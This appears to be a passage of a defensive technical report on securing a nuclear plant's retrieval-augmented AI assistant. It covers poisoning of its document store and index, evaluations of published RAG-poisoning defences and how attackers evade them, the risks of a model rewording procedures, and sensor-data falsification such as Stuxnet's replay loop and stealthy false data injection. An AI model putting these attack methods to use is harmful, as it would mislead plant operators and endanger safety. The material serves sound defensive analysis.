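A signed record doesn't prove that the conversion was correct. If someone has added a false correction rule to the program, the program will produce false text with a valid record. The plant can guard against this by running the conversion again on a second machine with separately installed software and comparing the results. Character recognition makes errors on old scans, so the two versions will often differ even without tampering. To keep the work manageable, staff could first check differences in numbers, units and words such as "not" against the page image.

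The index also needs protection, because someone can hide a passage without changing its text. In the two-number example from the first section, the right procedure had a similarity of 0.96 to the question. If someone replaces its stored vector with that of the passage about paint, the similarity falls to 0.60. The text is still correct and still matches its fingerprint, but the procedure may no longer reach the model. The record therefore includes a fingerprint of the vector as well. The plant should also let only the indexing program write to the index, give the assistant read-only access, and always rebuild the index from the files listed in the manifest.

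*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement that isolates a private document store from public content and encrypts sensitive vectors. In tests on four datasets, none of the texts the researchers injected were retrieved. This was probably due mostly to the isolation and filtering. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the vectors, but it doesn't stop an authorised program from adding a false passage.

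The last check runs when a worker asks a question. After the retriever selects passages, software recomputes their fingerprints, compares them with the signed records, and confirms that the manifest still lists each source as current. For ten passages, this should take well under a millisecond. It also catches an alteration made a minute earlier, which a weekly scan of the store would miss for days. The weekly scan is still useful for finding deleted files and changed vectors, because the check covers only the passages that the retriever finds.

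If a passage fails the check, the assistant should withhold it and raise an alarm. The worker may then get no answer, so the plant needs to keep a printed copy within reach. The checking program and its public key belong on a machine that the four administrators do not manage. Otherwise an intruder with one stolen password could alter the text and also defeat the check, either by switching it off or by replacing the public key with one that matches the intruder's own signatures.

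### Filters that look for suspicious passages

Some useful material will never have a signature, and a signed file can still be wrong. Researchers have tried to deal with false text by inspecting the passages after retrieval. Three such defences from 2026 show what this approach can achieve:

| Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Cost | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
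| TRIS | 67, 87 and 64% on three question sets | 3, 14 and 4% | Correct answers end up 2, 16 and 6 points below the level without an attack | Attackers who know which second embedding model it uses |
| RAGuard | 3–10% | 0% | With 30% false text, the right document is among the top five for 27% of questions instead of 32% | PoisonedRAG's texts, and false documents that support each other |
| GuardRAG, with Llama-2-13B | 77, 80 and 87% | 6, 2 and 8% | Correct answers fall from 90% to 72% when sound passages paraphrase each other | One or two false passages, which it leaves in place by design |

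TRIS runs the retrieved passages through up to three filters. One converts them to vectors with a second embedding model, sorts them into groups and keeps the largest. Another removes passages whose opening words closely repeat the question, as PoisonedRAG's texts do. An optional third filter has a language model answer the question without the retrieved passages, then removes passages that strongly contradict that answer.

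Bin Munir and colleagues found that the filter for repeated questions provided most of the protection. On one question set, it cut the attack success rate from 67% to 4% by itself. But it is easy to evade. When the attacker rephrased the question, attacks still succeeded 32% of the time against the first two filters together. Adding the language model's check lowered this to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%, but each question took 16 to 19 seconds longer.

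The language model's check would do little for plant-specific values. When Bin Munir and colleagues tested it on ten questions about events after the model's training, it abstained every time and left the other filters to remove the false passages. TRIS also needs many passages to compare. With only five retrieved per question, the attacks still succeeded 85–93% of the time. If the filters remove every passage, TRIS gives the model the unfiltered passages and logs a warning. That default may suit a general search tool, but it is wrong for emergency advice.

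In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that tests how much each passage affects the answer. It answers once with all five passages, then five more times, leaving out a different one each time. It removes the passage whose absence changes the answer most or makes the model more certain before writing the final answer. They also trained the retriever to rank false texts lower, but the removal step alone was enough to bring the measured attack success rate to zero.

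That zero is less impressive than it looks, because the attacks were fairly weak rewrites that succeeded at most 10% of the time without any defence. The method can miss two false passages that agree, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Kumar and colleagues also warn that a wrong value close to the right one, such as a date one year off, may change the answer too little to stand out. The method could miss the difference between 5% and 15% on a tank gauge for the same reason. Worse, if only one passage gives the correct level, removing it changes the answer most, so the method may discard the passage the operator needs.

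*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for false documents that resemble each other. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, drops near-duplicates and groups the rest by similarity. It then removes the most suspicious group of three or more, favouring groups that are large, tightly packed and close to the question. This works well against five coordinated texts, but a lone false document never forms a group. An attacker who knew the defence and made the texts less similar still succeeded 23% of the time.

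Sound documents can resemble each other too. In one of Jiao and colleagues' examples, which asked what county a Pennsylvania town belongs to, GuardRAG removed all five false passages along with four correct ones, leaving only an advertisement for apartments. A plant's manuals, training handouts and work instructions often repeat the same point in slightly different words, so the plant would have to measure how often such a filter removes sound documents from its own collection before using it.

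### When passages vote

Another defence is to have the model answer from each passage separately and then take the most common answer. Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages about a limit that many documents mention, and seven give the right value while three give a false one. The most common answer is then the right value. If the model had read all ten together, one persuasive false passage might have led it to give the false value.

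The vote works because seven passages contain the right value. A plant's documents are often different. The correct torque for a bolt may appear only in the manufacturer's manual, and the other nine passages may discuss the pump without mentioning it. If passages without an answer abstain, the outcome depends on very few votes:

| Passages with the right value | Passages with the false value | Passages without a value | Result |
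|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0 | Right value wins |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | Tie |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | False value wins |
| 0, because somebody altered the original | 1 | 9 | False value wins |

In general, the right value wins only if more passages support it than support the false one. If only one authoritative passage supports the right value, a single false passage forces a tie.

In Qian's tests with one false document per question, voting cut the attack's success rate from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that attacks still succeeded 3–44% of the time against a voting defence called RobustRAG, depending on the attack, model and question set. When Jiao and colleagues inserted five false texts per question and retrieved ten passages, attacks on Llama-2-13B succeeded 62–76% of the time despite RobustRAG. Generating ten separate answers also takes about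 ten times as long as generating one.

Separating the passages can itself cause harm. If the conversion splits a caution from its step, a model that sees only the step will leave out the caution.

Repeated text makes a majority even less informative. If seven passages are all copied from one manual, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the manual alone, and if somebody altered the manual before it was copied, all seven will be wrong. A fairer vote would count independent sources, but identifying them already requires a record of where each passage came from.

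Once a plant has that record, it can name the authoritative document for each kind of value, such as the current signed manual for bolt torques, instead of choosing values by vote. The assistant then takes the torque from that manual even if nine other passages disagree. It should still show the disagreement to the worker, because either the other documents are out of date or something has gone wrong with the manual.

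### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the contents are true. If an intruder alters the manufacturer's master file before the plant receives it, and the plant's reviewer misses the change, the plant will sign a false manual and every later check will pass.

An insider with the right to sign can do the same on purpose. Requiring signatures from two people in different departments makes this harder, since the insider then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. Carelessness is probably the greater risk. If the second person signs whatever the first has signed, only one person has reviewed the document. The second signer should compare the important values with a source that the first signer did not supply.

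Reports from outside the plant are a more common problem, because local staff often can't check them. They may arrive unsigned. A signature lets the plant detect changes made in transit, but the plant still relies on the sender to get the facts right. Excluding all such reports would make the document store safer, but the plant would lose warnings of faults that its own staff have not yet seen.

One option is to limit the smaller store for emergency advice to signed, current plant documents and keep outside reports elsewhere, where engineers can search them when planning maintenance. A false report then can't displace an approved passage when operators are short of time. The drawback is that operators may not see a useful warning until someone acts on it.

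For less urgent work, the plant can keep everything searchable and label the unverified material. The application should take the label from the passage record and print it next to the answer, because a language model may leave it out or give it too little weight. When Zhurekbay and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to be sceptical of retrieved text, single false documents still succeeded 13–37% of the time. If three-quarters of answers carry a "not verified" label, workers will soon stop noticing it, which is a good reason to verify the most frequently used documents first.

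When operators need something from an outside report, a second reviewer, an engineer who knows the equipment, can bring it into the protected store. The engineer compares the report with the plant's own test results and drawings, writes a short summary of what applies locally, and signs the summary instead of the original report. Given the false report that a pump had run safely with its tank at 5%, the engineer would find that this plant's pump starts to suck in air at 8% and reject the claim. The engineer should get that figure from a test record or drawing outside the assistant's store, because searching the store might return the same false report.

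## Protecting procedure texts

A valid signature on a procedure file doesn't guarantee that the operator reads the approved text, because a language model may reword it before displaying it. Operators carry out a procedure step by step, and its approvers agreed to exact words, so a fair summary that would be enough for many other documents is not enough here. "Open the valve when pressure is below 28 bar" and "open the valve to bring pressure below 28 bar" look similar but are different instructions. A wrong number or an old revision can lead the operator to take the wrong action. A missing caution is harder to notice because the step still makes sense without it.

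Stricter protection is also affordable here, because the example plant has only 1,200 controlled procedures.

### How plants already control procedures

US nuclear plants control their procedures under Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, which sets quality assurance rules for activities that affect safety-related functions. Criterion V requires staff to follow documented instructions, procedures or drawings for this work. Criterion VI, on document control, requires authorised people to review and approve each document and each change before release. The plant must then distribute the document to where the work is done, and staff must use it there. The organisations that approved the original must also approve any change, unless the plant designates another. The current text is in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations.

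A reworded version of a procedure has not gone through the plant's document control or validation. Each procedure has a number, a revision and an effective date. Document controllers issue the new revision and withdraw the old one, and workers check that their copy is current before starting. Plants also validate emergency procedures by having crews follow them in a simulator, or walk through them in the control room, to see whether the steps work in that order and in the time available.

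Criterion VI doesn't mention copies made for software, so it is unclear how it applies to the assistant's extracted text. If operators act on that text, it serves as a controlled document, yet in the example four administrators can change it without review. Under a cautious reading, every version an operator might act on needs the same approval as the master. A plant that prefers a looser reading should at least keep the extracted text off operators' screens.

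Computer-based procedures raised similar questions well before language models did. In *Procedure Parsing*, Whitmore (2022) described the industry's ongoing move from paper to electronic copies such as PDFs on tablets. *AutoGraph* (2025), a paper on automating procedures in digital control rooms, names NUREG/CR-6634 as the NRC's guidance for designing more capable systems. It adds that many of these systems suit human readers better than machines and struggle with complex conditions. IEEE 1786, an industry guide, divides computer-based procedures into three types. The simplest only displays the text, the next also shows live plant values and evaluates the conditions in each step, and the most advanced lets operators control equipment from the procedure. Each added function brings more data that someone could falsify.

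*Digital Procedure Systems for Nuclear Reactors* (Ulrich, Folk and colleagues, 2026) points out that moving to digital procedures changes how staff write, approve, issue, carry out and preserve them as controlled records. An assistant adds another copy of the procedures for staff to maintain.

The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), would let US applicants choose a new, shorter Appendix T instead of Appendix B if their plant follows a reference plant that has already been built and run. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the NRC cites concerns about how Appendix B fits modern practices. The proposed criterion on documents still covers review, approval and revision, but it has no clause on using documents at the place of work or on who must approve changes. A plant that chose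 Appendix T would be wise to add both to its own programme. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the Commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### From the approved master to the model's input

Suppose the example plant issues revision 12 of its procedure for cooling down the reactor after a shutdown. A procedure writer drafts it, a second person approves it, and the document controllers release a PDF and replace the paper copies in the control room. The ordinary controls work up to this point. Software then makes the assistant's copy, which can be wrong even without an attack.

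The page layout is the first obstacle. Many emergency procedures have two columns. The left column lists each action and its expected response, and the right column lists what operators should do if they don't get that response. An extraction program that reads straight across the page mixes the two columns. One that reads down each column keeps the sentences whole but separates each check from its fallback. A table of pressure limits at different coolant temperatures can also come out as a string of numbers, with nothing to show which limit belongs to which temperature.

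In *Structured Digitization of Nuclear Power Plant Operating Procedures Using Large Language Models* (2026), Kim, Ulrich and colleagues used a language model to rebuild the structure of old procedures. They gave it explicit rules for the output, compared the results with versions that people had prepared, and let reviewers refine the rules. Comparison with human-prepared versions is essential because a language model converting a procedure can also reword a step or follow an instruction hidden in the file.

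Karnik, Kim and colleagues show in *Data-Driven Reduced-Order Models of Control Room Procedural Execution* (2026) how much structure a procedure text can lose. The emergency procedure they studied has 36 main steps, along with substeps, notes, cautions, fallbacks and jumps to other steps. They described the plant by seven yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the emergency diesel generators had started. These give 128 combinations, of which 96 are physically possible, and software traced the path through the procedure for each one.

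A plant could use this method to test conversions by running the same scenarios through a hand-checked version and the converted one. Any difference between the paths could point to a lost fallback or a wrong jump. The test would miss a changed number, though, because a scenario specifies only whether the pressure is below the limit. The path is the same whether the limit in the text is 28 or 48 bar.

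Next, software splits the text into passages. If it cuts every 200 words, it will eventually separate a caution from its step. A better method is to cut only between main steps, process each step separately and put the results back in the original order. *Supporting System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction* (2026) uses this method on test procedures for network switches.

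In plant procedures, a caution usually stands before the step it concerns, so a program that starts a new passage at each step number would attach the caution for step 12 to the end of step 11. The program must be adjusted to recognise cautions and move them to the step that follows. The network-switch software also returns an empty list when a step lacks a certain kind of content. If a plant's converter handled cautions that way, a step that had lost its caution would look the same as one that never had one. Counting the cautions in both versions helps catch such losses. If the master has 14 and the converted text has 13, someone should find out why.

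If revisions take effect at 8 a.m. and the import program runs at 2 a.m., the assistant keeps each old revision for 18 hours after its replacement. If the plant revises every procedure twice a year, for a total of 2,400 revisions, an average of about five procedures in the assistant are out of date at any moment (2,400 × 18 ÷ 8,760 hours). The import may also add revision 12 without removing revision 11. Their passages are nearly identical, so the retriever is nearly as likely to return the old one. The plant can prevent both errors by updating the signed manifest at the moment a revision takes effect.

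Temporary changes are the hardest case because comparing the assistant's text with the signed master file may not reveal them. When a valve is out of service for a few days, staff may attach an approved sheet to the paper copy in the control room and leave the master unchanged. The assistant's text then matches the master but is still wrong. The plant has to register each temporary change electronically, with an expiry date, so that the software can show the change with the step or, more simply, withhold the step and send the operator to the paper copy.

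### Paraphrase, quotation or selection

Even if the right text reaches the model, the plant still has to decide how much the model may do with it.

The most convenient design lets the model explain the procedure in its own words. It can combine steps from several documents and answer questions such as "what do I do next?" But software cannot reliably confirm that the new wording means the same as the approved wording. Models also add details of their own. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes using OpenAI's GPT-4o to guide a test rig from idle to power generation. The system appropriately asked for more information when a situation was ambiguous, but it also recommended changes in 5% increments with 30-second holds. Such numbers may be sensible for a test rig, but a control room operator would have trouble telling them from approved ones.

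In the second design, the model must quote the text of a procedure step and give the procedure number, revision and step number. Separate software fetches that step from the signed master and compares the two texts character by character. If they differ, the software withholds the answer and raises an alarm.

The comparison has to be strict. One false digit in a step of 120 characters leaves 99.2% of the text unchanged, so a rule that accepts a 99% match would let it through. The software can ignore a short, fixed list of harmless differences, such as a line break or an extra space, but it must never ignore a difference in digits, decimal points, minus signs, units or symbols such as "<". It also has to compare the quotation with the named step, not the whole collection, because "Close the isolation valve" probably appears in dozens of procedures and refers to a different valve in most of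 them.

Strict comparison also causes false alarms. If conversion leaves a harmless but unlisted difference in 2% of steps, the chance that a 36-step procedure contains at least one blocked step is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%. Operators would soon stop using such a tool. The plant can avoid most of these false alarms by producing one text version of each procedure, having people check it against the PDF, and approving and signing both together. The model and the comparison software then work from the same text. At two hours per procedure, checking all 1,200 would take 2,400 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work, and every revision would add a little more.

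A quotation can also be accurate but incomplete. If the model quotes step 12 without the caution above it, every quoted character still matches the master. The software should therefore compare the whole block, including the step, its cautions and notes, and its fallback. Once it has fetched that block from the master, it may as well display the master's copy. The model's quotation is then mainly useful for checking whether the model was reading the right text.

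The third design goes further by limiting the model to selecting one of 1,200 procedure numbers. A simple program without a language model checks that the number is on the current list and opens the approved pages on a separate display. This makes prompt injection much less dangerous. A hidden command can still make the model pick the wrong number, but it can't put a false instruction on the screen.

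The separate display is less convenient because operators have to read the procedure themselves, and the model can't explain a difficult step unless the plant allows that on another screen, which would bring back the first design's problems. As with the checking program for the document store, the four office administrators must have no access to the separate display or its copy of the masters.

### An altered pressure limit

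In step 12 of the invented cooldown procedure, operators check that reactor coolant pressure is below 28 bar before they open the valves to a low-pressure cooling system, whose pipes are rated for 42 bar. An intruder with an administrator's password changes 28 to 48 in the extracted text. Three days later, the plant shuts down and an operator asks the assistant when to open the valves.

If the pressure is falling by 30 bar an hour, it takes 40 minutes to drop from 48 bar to 28. An operator who trusted the false limit could open the valves 40 minutes too early, while the pressure was still nearly 6 bar above the rating of the pipes. Real plants often have an interlock that keeps such valves shut at high pressure, but the example leaves it out to show the effect of the text alone.

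The fingerprint check on retrieved passages, described for the document store, would stop this change under any of the designs. The table covers cases where the check is missing or has failed, as well as some errors that the check couldn't catch even if it were working.

| What goes wrong | Model paraphrases | Software checks a full quotation | Model only selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes 28 to 48 in the extracted text | The operator reads 48, and nothing in the design catches it | The software finds the mismatch on Thursday, before anything appears on the screen | The operator reads 28, but the altered copy stays undiscovered until the next scan |
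| The model writes 48 although its input says 28 | The operator reads 48 | The software finds the mismatch before display | The model's wording never reaches the operator |
| The conversion loses a caution | The caution is missing from the answer | The software notices the missing caution | The operator sees the caution |
| Someone alters the master before approval | The operator reads 48 | The texts match, and the operator reads 48 | The operator reads 48 |
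| The model picks the wrong procedure | The answer sounds right | The quotation is accurate but from the wrong procedure | The display shows the wrong procedure accurately |

Selection prevents the harm on Thursday but doesn't reveal that someone has broken into the conversion server. Quotation prevents the harm and also reveals the break-in. A plant could combine them by displaying the master and also requiring a quotation, which software compares with the master in the background. A mismatch would then alert the security staff without taking the procedure away from the operator.

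No display design helps if the master copy is wrong, so reviewers have to find the error before approval. Criterion III of Appendix B requires plants to translate the design basis correctly into procedures, so a reviewer should compare the limit in step 12 with the design documents for the low-pressure system. The pipes are rated for 42 bar, so a limit of 48 bar is clearly wrong. A simulator run might also expose the error, but only if the simulator models how high pressure affects those pipes.

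Selection with a separate display seems best for steps that operators carry out. Exact quotation is reasonable for planning work, where people have time to open the source. Paraphrase is useful for background questions, such as why a limit exists, as long as the answer appears away from the procedure and nobody takes an operating value from it.

### When the model picks the wrong procedure

Selecting the wrong text is the main remaining risk. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) tested RAG on troubleshooting procedures for a large industrial system. When the question described the problem accurately, the right block of text was among the first four results 41% of the time and in first place 34% of the time. With inaccurate questions, these figures fell to 19% and 10%. For 5 of the 25 accurate questions, the system never found the right block.

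The researchers note that related procedures can still help an operator form a plan. That is reasonable for troubleshooting but much less reassuring in an emergency. A display that automatically opened the first result would have shown the wrong text for about two-thirds of the accurate questions. The system wasn't nuclear, and a nuclear plant's consistent procedure titles and numbers should make retrieval easier. But a site with two similar reactors has two nearly identical sets of procedures, and a question that doesn't name the reactor fits both.

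Some designs choose a procedure without a query from the operator, who may struggle to phrase a good one under stress. *NuHF Claw* (2026), a research system for digital control rooms, feeds 33 operating parameters from a reactor simulator into a model that diagnoses the event and starts the procedure support. Because the choice of procedure then depends on sensor data, someone who falsifies the readings may be able to call up the wrong procedure without changing any text. The system also links each procedure step to a path through the control-room screens. A false link could send an operator from a correct instruction to the wrong control, so the plant would have to approve and sign the links as well.

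Often a fixed table can link each alarm to its own numbered response procedure, so the plant doesn't need a language model to choose one. Where a model does choose, the display should show two or three candidate procedures, each with its title, the reactor it applies to and its entry conditions, which are the plant conditions under which operators should start it. The operator then checks those conditions against the control panel's own instruments before taking the first step.

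## Protecting sensor feeds

Checking a procedure's entry conditions against the control panel helps only if the instruments show the true state of the plant. Staff can review and approve documents before the model uses them, but they don't have time to do this for every sensor reading. At one reading a second from each of its 2,000 sensor tags, the example assistant takes in about 173 million readings a day.

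### Where a reading can change

The water level in a backup pump's tank is a good test case, because operators must switch the pump to another source when the level falls to 15%. Suppose the true level is 14% and falling by 10 percentage points an hour. A transmitter on the tank sends the level to a controller, a small industrial computer that scales and labels the value. From there the value passes through the plant network, the historian and the one-way gateway to the office copy that the assistant reads. Someone with access could falsify it anywhere on this route:

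| Place | Alteration | What the assistant reads |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter | Shift the calibration up by 5 points | 19% |
| Controller's scaling | Raise the top of the range from 100% to 150% | 21% |
| Controller's labels | Swap the labels of the two tanks | The level of the other tank |
| Plant network | Hold every message back for half an hour | 19%, which was true half an hour ago |
| Plant historian | Change the time stamps | A record in which the level fell only after the pump had stopped |
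| Gateway's transfer program | Stop sending this tag | The last value that arrived, until someone notices |
| Office copy | Overwrite the value | Any value the intruder likes |

Several of these alterations leave the sensor readings themselves unchanged. Swapping labels assigns a correct reading to the wrong tank, and changing a time stamp can make an effect appear to precede its cause. For example, if a pump stopped because the water ran low, but the altered record shows the pump stopping first, software that looks for root causes may attribute the shutdown to the motor.

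Data altered early on its route can mislead the control room as well as the assistant. Comparing the assistant's input with the control panel can therefore expose tampering in the historian or the office copy, but it won't expose a false value from a transmitter or controller that also feeds the panel.

### Stuxnet's 21 seconds

The best-known falsification of sensor readings was carried out inside controllers by Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Langner (2013) analysed its code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* and found that an early version and a later one damaged the plant's centrifuges in different ways.

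The early version of Stuxnet, which someone uploaded to a virus-scanning service in 2007, attacked the system that protects the centrifuges from high gas pressure. It placed itself between the controller's program and its input and output signals. When the attack began, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and played them back in a loop. Meanwhile it closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but couldn't leave. The controller's program kept running on the recorded values, but its commands no longer reached the valves. The operators' screens and software alarms got their data from the controller, so they would have shown a normal plant while the pressure rose.

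Langner infers that the attack also overwrote the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the separate devices controlling the relief valves read any pressure as normal. He acknowledges some uncertainty about this.

The later version, which dates from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. Langner found that it suspended the controller's program for up to an hour, which left the old speed values in memory for any monitoring software to read. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a frozen value looked right. This method was simpler than the recorded loop, which popular accounts often wrongly attribute to this version. The rotors went from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 and, in another run, down to 120. Staff could probably have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

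An attack like Stuxnet is hard to defend an AI model against. Stuxnet replayed recorded sensor readings from a compromised controller, so every device after the controller could have worked correctly and still delivered false data. Having the controller sign its readings would not have helped, because it would have signed the recorded ones with new time stamps.

A short recording replayed in a loop can be detected because the random noise in a real signal practically never repeats exactly. If noise gives each reading one of five equally likely values, independently of the last, the chance that 21 readings in a row match the previous 21 is 1 in 5²¹, or about 2 in a quadrillion. Software can easily check for such repeats, and for signals that have stopped varying, but it needs the raw data. A data historian that drops points to save space may delete the noise that would reveal the loop. An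 intruder can also evade detection by using a recording several hours long or by adding fresh noise.

### False readings that agree with each other

Plants install redundant sensors partly so that a wrong reading will stand out from the others. Power grid operators similarly estimate the state of the whole network from many meters and look for readings that don't fit. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009) that an attacker can defeat this check with false data injection, which means feeding invented readings into a system in place of the true ones.

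Their analysis starts from a simple model of measurement:

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here *z* is the list of *m* readings, and *x* is the list of *n* quantities that the operator wants to know. The matrix *H* converts any state *x* into the readings that perfect meters would show, and *e* contains the measurement errors. Software calculates the estimate *x̂* that fits the readings best, giving more weight to more accurate meters. With more readings than unknowns, the fit is almost never exact. The differences that remain are the residual:

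$$r = z - H\hat{x}$$

The software then squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. If the result exceeds a threshold, the software reports that at least one reading is bad.

Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimate by *c*. They add the amounts *a* = *Hc* to the readings, which are exactly the changes that the meters would show if the true state had moved by *c*. The best-fitting estimate therefore becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

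$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The added terms cancel, so the residual is unchanged. If the original readings passed the check, the altered ones pass too, however large *c* is.

For example, when three gauges measure the pressure in one pipe, the pressure is the only unknown, and *H* is a column of three ones because each gauge should read that pressure. If the gauges are equally accurate, the best estimate is the mean of their readings.

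| Case | Readings | Mean | Residuals | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 100.0, 100.2, 99.8 | 100.0 | 0.0, 0.2, −0.2 | 0.28 |
| One gauge raised by 6 | 106.0, 100.2, 99.8 | 102.0 | 4.0, −1.8, −2.2 | 4.91 |
| Two gauges raised by 6 | 106.0, 106.2, 99.8 | 104.0 | 2.0, 2.2, −4.2 | 5.15 |
| All three raised by 6 | 106.0, 106.2, 105.8 | 106.0 | 0.0, 0.2, −0.2 | 0.28 |

If the error of each gauge has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the plant accepts a false alarm in 1% of checks, the threshold is about 0.61. The check easily catches one or two false gauges but can't catch three. With two false gauges, the untampered one has the largest residual, so software that automatically discards the worst-fitting reading would remove the only true one and report a pressure of 106.1.

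Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker who controls any *m* − *n* + 1 meters can always build a hidden attack, where *m* is the number of meters and *n* the number of unknowns. For three gauges and one unknown, that means all three. In a grid, a much smaller share can be enough if the attacker chooses well, because each meter depends on only a few of the unknowns. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, changing ten was usually enough to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount. At the weakest points of the test grids, four meters were enough to introduce some hidden error. An attacker who could reach only a random set of meters needed roughly 30–70% of them for a reasonable chance of success.

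The simulations used a simplified, linear model of power flow, and the attacker had to know *H*. Grid operators usually keep that information secret, although Liu and colleagues point out that commercial maps and satellite photos reveal some of it. Secrecy doesn't protect three gauges on one pipe, because anyone can guess that they should agree. An intruder with access to the historian could study years of normal data to learn more complicated relations between plant signals.

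A fourth gauge that the intruder can't reach would reveal the attack. If it still shows 100.0 while the others show about 106, the mean is 104.5 and the fourth gauge's residual is −4.5. The software would raise an alarm but again identify the untampered gauge as the faulty one. Staff should therefore inspect all four gauges when they disagree, rather than trust the majority.

### How well detectors work

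Attackers don't always fake every related sensor reading consistently, so software may be able to detect tampering by checking related readings against each other. Researchers have tested such detectors on recordings from real facilities, with mixed results.

In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four methods of detecting falsified data, using 30 days of recordings from METL, a liquid-sodium test facility at Argonne National Laboratory that has no radioactive components. They altered copies of the recordings from 214 sensors and settings in 15 ways, each at five strengths, and ran every method on every version, for a total of 300 experiments. The results were scored by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen falsified sample a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one.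 A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Attack | What the researchers did to the data | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Physics violation | Broke the normal thermodynamic relations between sensors | 0.903 |
| Temperature spike | Added brief rises at staggered times | 0.812 |
| Coordinated attack on several sites | Blanked out some readings and imposed set patterns on others | 0.739 |
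| Valve sequence | Faked a series of valve movements | 0.678 |
| Replay | Inserted earlier readings | 0.643 |
| Transplanted data | Inserted rescaled readings as if from another facility | 0.611 |
| Slow erosion of trust | Made readings less precise and added noise, as an ageing sensor might | 0.592 |

According to the paper's abstract, the coordinated attack was the most detectable, but in the detailed results detectors scored much higher on two others. The score for the coordinated attack also doesn't show that detectors can find coordinated false data in general. Blanked readings and set patterns are easy to spot, while the attack of Liu and colleagues keeps all the readings consistent. The transplanted data are closer to that attack because they preserved realistic relations between sensors, and detectors did only slightly better than chance on them.

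Change-point detection, which looks for sudden shifts in a signal's statistics, had the highest average score across all attacks, at 0.785. The lowest, 0.580, came from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data and flags whatever it reproduces badly. The low scores may be partly because some attacks were very mild. The weakest delay lasted 0.3 seconds and the weakest replay 18 seconds, but the researchers had converted all the data to one value every 30 seconds, so changes that short would barely show up. But stronger attacks weren't consistently easier to detect, and in two scenarios they were harder.

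In *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) tested a replay attack much like Stuxnet's on signals from Purdue University's small research reactor. In one to six of nine signals, they replaced the readings from an emergency shutdown with 20 seconds of steady readings repeated five times, so that the reactor seemed to stay at power. An autoencoder flagged readings it could not reconstruct accurately, and a second program calculated how much each signal contributed to the error. Together they correctly identified 95–99% of each replayed stretch, but took about ten seconds to identify the false signals. At the chosen threshold, the autoencoder also flagged about 3% of normal data.

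In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) tested whether a system could detect falsified readings that show a shutdown while the reactor stays at high power. Their neural network, trained only on normal operation, predicted the neutron count five seconds ahead. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error stayed below 0.02 on genuine data, including real shutdowns, and rose to about 0.15 on falsified data. The whole system detected the false data with more than 93% accuracy and under 1% false positives.

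Replay was probably easier to detect at Purdue than at METL because the Purdue reactor was shutting down. A recording of steady operation conflicts with almost every other signal during a shutdown, but looks much like live data when the plant is running steadily. A slowly failing bearing changes the signals less than a shutdown does, so the Purdue figures may be too optimistic for condition monitoring.

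In both Purdue studies, the researchers did not falsify the signals that show whether each control rod is moving. Those signals played the same role as the fourth gauge on the pipe. An intruder who also falsified them would be much harder to detect.

### Telling an attack from a fault

When an alarm goes off, staff need to know whether the cause is a broken sensor or an intruder. A technician can replace a broken sensor, but an intruder may have altered any other reading from the same system.

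In *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning* (2024), a study for the NRC at the Purdue reactor, Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues trained three classifiers on 67 plant signals and 11 computer network signals. The first separates normal from abnormal operation, the second detects attacks that flood the network with traffic, and the third distinguishes abnormal events involving false data from other abnormal events. On events like those in training, all three scored at or near 100% on the F1 measure, which accounts for both missed events and false alarms.

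The researchers then falsified signals that they had left unaltered during training. The classifier for abnormal operation missed 361 of 1,540 abnormal samples. The classifier for false data labelled all 7,522 samples as false, although only 1,541 were, and its F1 score fell to 34%.

Even the near-perfect scores are little evidence of how well the classifier would recognize real faults, because the "malfunction" data were a relabeled copy of the data for the basic cyberattack, in which the reactor fails to shut down when the operator presses the button. The classifier learned to tell that event from the same event with injected readings, and the data included no broken sensors. The report concludes that AI can tell cyber events from other events "with reasonable performance", but this experiment is too narrow to support that.

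The project's network classifier failed at first because it had learned to rely on the temperature of a computer's processor, which happened to be lower when the researchers recorded the attacks. They found the mistake only because they had chosen a type of model whose decisions they could inspect. A plant should test a detector on attack data from several days, so that it doesn't mistake such a coincidence for successful detection.

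Dahm and colleagues use fixed rules to recognise false data. For example, if a control rod's position changes by more than 0.7 cm in a second while the movement signal shows the rod standing still, and this happens twice in a row, the system flags the data as false. They argue that an equipment malfunction can't cause such a mismatch, but that seems too strong, because a faulty position sensor could. The mismatch is still a useful reason to investigate.

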